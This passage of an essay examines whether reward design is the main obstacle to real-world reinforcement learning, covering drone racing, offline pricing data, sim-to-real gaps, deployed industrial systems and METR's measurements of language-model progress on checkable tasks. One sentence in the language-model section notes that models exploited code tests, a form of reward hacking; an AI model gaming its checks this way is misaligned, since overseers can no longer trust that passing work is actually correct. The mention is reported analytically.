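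The learning agent differed from the controllers it was compared with in both its optimiser and its objective, so Song and colleagues ran two more experiments in simulation to separate the two effects. They first trained an agent on the same quadratic cost that the trajectory-tracking controller used. On average, this agent strayed further from the plan than the controller did. Both flew the optimal lap time in the simple simulator but failed in the realistic one.

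Two agents then trained with the same learning algorithm, one rewarded for following the plan and the other for approaching the next gate. In the realistic simulator, the first failed, while the second passed every gate and kept its lap times low.

| Optimiser | Follow the planned flight | Approach the next gate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Failed in the realistic simulator | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Failed in the realistic simulator | Passed every gate |

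A timetable causes trouble when the drone falls behind it. If a weak battery puts the drone a tenth of a second late at 30 metres per second, it is 3 metres from where it should be. The tracking objective then rewards catching up, even if that means cutting a corner and hitting a gate. The gate reward has no timetable, so a late drone can take the best route from where it is.

### What the drone study leaves open

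Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning outperformed optimal control because it had a better objective, not because it optimised better. The "not tested" entry in the table complicates this conclusion. Classic optimal control methods cannot optimise the gate reward because they need objectives with a simpler mathematical form, so only the learning agent could use the better objective. An engineer could reasonably conclude that weak optimisers had been forcing designers to use poor objectives.

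The gate reward also took some design. The real aim is to finish quickly, and the researchers describe all three objectives as proxies for it. If a gate is 10 metres away, the reward for progress towards it adds up to about 10 before discounting, whether the drone takes one second or five, because the distances cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. Discounting makes the total higher for a faster drone. With 100 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, steady progress to the gate earns about 6.3 if it takes one second and about 2.0 if it takes five.

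Racing is an unusually convenient task in other ways. Everyone agrees on what a good lap is, and the collision penalty, equal to 10 metres of progress, only has to suit a racing drone. Motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's position almost perfectly. Training took ten minutes in a simulator where crashes did no damage, and the agent then won its race against three professional pilots. The study is strong evidence that the objective can matter more than the optimiser, but it can't show whether the objective matters more than data, sensors or safety, because the researchers had largely dealt with those.

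### Nine practical challenges

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list nine difficulties that engineers meet outside the laboratory:

1. The agent has to learn from fixed records of another controller's decisions.
2. The real system provides little data.
3. There are many quantities to observe and control.
4. The agent must rarely or never break safety limits.
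5. The agent can't observe everything that matters.
6. The reward is unspecified, has several aims or has to account for risk.
7. Operators want to understand the agent's decisions.
8. The agent has to decide as fast as the system requires.
9. Sensors, actuators or rewards have long or unknown delays.

The reward is only one of the nine categories, but the paper does not rank them, so readers can infer little about their importance from the count. The categories also overlap. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators often take safety limits for granted and never state them. An agent that breaks an unstated limit has a faulty objective as well as a safety problem.

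Other difficulties would remain even with a perfect reward. Suppose a pump gives the same pressure reading whether it is new or worn, but should run at full speed when new and half speed when worn. An agent that sees only the pressure has to choose the same speed for both, so it will be wrong for one. It needs another sensor or a record of how the pump has responded recently. Delays cause a similar problem. Song and colleagues simulated a delay of 40 milliseconds, so a drone at its top speed of 108 km/h would travel 1.2 metres before the agent's command took effect.

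### Too little data, or the wrong data

How long an agent needs to practise depends heavily on the system. At 100 decisions a second, a million decisions take less than three hours. At one decision an hour, they take 114 years, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention systems with steps of an hour or even several months. There is also often only one copy of the system to practise on.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on systems that interact with people and identifies two main challenges: the agent gets too little practice, and the environment changes so much between deployments that designers have to revise the system. For example, people may delete a phone app that learns when to send health advice if it experiments with too many badly timed messages. The paper attributes the success of the Gran Turismo agent partly to a realistic simulator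 and a task that stayed much the same. But that agent had also needed a revised reward before it would overtake, so a good simulator was not enough by itself.

An experiment in Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) keeps the objective fixed and changes the data. A simulated shop offers each of 40 customers one of six discounts, from 0% to 25%. The reward is the profit on each sale, which the shop knows exactly. Customers come to expect the average discount offered so far, and are less likely to buy when a new offer falls below it. The task is to rank six pricing policies using 500 recorded runs.

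When the records came from random discounts, a standard estimation method ranked the six policies no better than guessing, with an average correlation of −0.04 between its ranking and the true one. With the same number of runs from a mixture of seven past pricing policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. The best of the six policies offered almost no discounts, which leads customers to expect very little discounting. Random discounts seldom produced such low expectations, so those records contained almost no information about how customers would behave under the best policy. The shop had the right objective in both cases, but it couldn't tell from the random records which policy best achieved it.

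### Differences between simulation and reality

Engineers often turn to simulators because practice on the real system is slow or dangerous. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the sim-to-real gap as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the policy's scores on the same measure in simulation and in reality. If the measure is the drones' success rate, and the simple simulator is the starting point, the gap is 44 percentage points for trajectory tracking, 26 for contouring control and 15 for reinforcement learning. So a better objective may reduce the gap. Part of the difference may come from domain randomisation, in which designers vary the simulator's properties during training so that the agent learns to cope with a range of conditions. The experiment that compared two objectives did not use it, and the gate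 reward still did better.

Da and colleagues trace the gap between simulation and reality to four sources: what the agent observes, how its actions take effect, how the system responds, and the reward. Designers often develop the reward in a simulator and overlook cases that occur only in reality. Rewriting the reward can correct these omissions but not errors in how the simulator responds. The Darmstadt heating agent saved money in simulation but not on the real plant, and a better simulator would probably have helped more than new reward weights.

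### Where companies use learning agents

Rawat also reviews confirmed deployments outside games and robotics and finds few that are adequately documented. In most of them, the agent controls a small part of a system that already worked without it.

| System | What the agent decides | What the existing system does |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | Which videos to add to a shortlist | Ranks the shortlist and builds the page |
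| DiDi ride-hailing | How much an assignment is worth in the long run | Matches drivers to passengers every two seconds |
| Meta advertising | The settings of a bidding rule | Places the bids |
| Hanting hotels | The average discount | Divides the rooms among types of booking |
| BCOOLER building cooling | Target temperatures and which equipment to run | Carries out the settings and takes over if no safe option remains |

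Improvements measured against live controls are typically one or two percent, although the reported gains were larger in some trials. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% in a pilot at five hotels, and BCOOLER saved 9% and 13% of cooling energy at two sites.

BCOOLER's reward is simply the energy used in each five-minute step, with the sign reversed. Most of its complexity comes from learning safely from limited data. It learns from records of past operation, and for each possible action it predicts the sensor readings that have to stay within limits. It allows an action only if

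$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted reading, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose water must stay at or below 7 °C. With $\alpha = 2$, a prediction of 6.6 °C with an uncertainty of 0.3 °C gives 7.2, so the system rejects the action. Better predictions would let it use more of the safe options, but a different reward would not.

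Other deployments did need work on the objective. Developers at DeepMind trained an agent to compress video with the best possible picture quality within a limit on file size. A weighted penalty for exceeding the limit was hard to tune because no single weight suited every video. They instead gave the agent +1 if it did better than its past average and −1 otherwise, with the size limit taking priority over picture quality. On the shopping site Tmall, revenue per visitor worked as a reward for pricing luxury goods but fluctuated too much for everyday goods, so developers there rewarded the change in revenue per visitor instead.

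Rawat advises companies to spend most of their implementation effort on data recording, safeguards, monitoring and retraining. The survey found no confirmed deployments in health care and only tests on historical data in finance. It attributes this to the difficulty of experimenting safely and the lack of fast, plentiful feedback. Finance fits poorly with the claim that reward design is the main obstacle, because profit is easy to measure. One study used a year and a half of detailed market data to train agents to sell a block of shares within a few minutes. The objective was clear, but the researchers did not test the agents in live trading. Trading firms may have working systems that they keep secret.

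A survey of deployed systems also can't show how many projects failed because nobody could define success. Companies naturally begin with tasks that already have a measure, such as viewing time, energy use or file size. Even then the measure may be a poor one, as viewing time is for YouTube.

### The "reward is enough" debate

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. For instance, an agent rewarded for delivering parcels on time might have to learn to read maps, predict traffic and talk to customers. If so, its designer would not need to reward each ability separately.

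Taylor agrees that reward can drive an agent to accomplish many tasks, but replies that "the reward function must come from somewhere", and that for now it has to come from a person. The two positions can both be true, because Silver and his co-authors describe what an agent could learn from a reward, while Taylor is concerned with how an organisation gets a suitable one. If one reward can produce a wide range of abilities, mistakes in it become more serious, since the agent will apply all those abilities to the wrong goal.

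Taylor's argument only partly supports the idea that reward design is the main obstacle, because people have to make many other choices too. They must decide whether the problem suits reinforcement learning, what the agent can observe and do, and when to deploy and retrain it. An agent with too many possible actions learns slowly, and one with too few may be unable to behave in the best way.

### Robots that learn by imitation

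A robot can learn some tasks without a reward function. An engineer records people operating the robot and trains a policy to predict what they would do in each situation. The training objective is to minimize prediction error, whether the task is folding towels or loading a dishwasher. This is good evidence that not every new task needs its own reward.

The engineer still has to define a finished task and count how often the robot completes it, because a small prediction error can hide poor performance. If a policy chooses correctly 99% of the time, a task takes 100 steps, and any mistake ruins it, the robot succeeds in only about 37% of attempts, assuming the mistakes are independent. In practice the robot may recover from some mistakes, while others may lead to situations that the recordings don't cover. Imitation also replaces the work of writing a reward with that of collecting demonstrations.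 Without some measure of success, the robot can't learn which of its own attempts improve on the person's.

### Language models and checkable tasks

Language models have improved rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, time horizons on METR's original tasks doubled every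 four months. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The pace of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so if the estimate is 10 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time.

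Newsroom America attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which suits both subjects because computers can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. The objective is missing if nobody can say what a good direction is. If everyone would recognise one after three years, however, the objective is clear enough, and the obstacle is that feedback comes too late to be much use in training.

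Progress in coding therefore fits the bottleneck claim without proving it. Software has a ready-made measure of success, even if Li and colleagues' GPU programs showed that models can exploit it. It also offers cheap practice. A model can run thousands of programs at once, a failed test damages nothing, and the program often runs in training much as it will in use. Comparing tasks that have only one of these advantages helps to separate them:

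| Task | Can a computer measure success? | Is practice cheap and safe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code with tests | Mostly | Yes | Rapid progress |
| Drone racing | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Faster than champion pilots |
| Cooling a building | Yes | No | Savings of 9% and 13% in two trials |
| Selling a block of shares | Yes | No | Tests on historical data only |
| Designing AI evaluations | No | Attempts are cheap, but experts must judge them | Improving, but still borderline |

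The cooling and share-trading cases suggest that a clear objective is not enough when practice is expensive. The last row comes from METR's tests of judgment, in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

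Models have improved on tasks without an exact reward, which counts against the strong claim that they can progress only where someone has supplied one. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to these tasks, or rewards based on human judgement may be good enough to help. The weaker results on these tasks still fit the more modest claim that progress is harder without a reliable score.

OpenAI has similarly found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The original tasks were easier and more checkable, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered, and people disagree about how to interpret it. Progress is also hard to measure without a reliable score. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's report, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.
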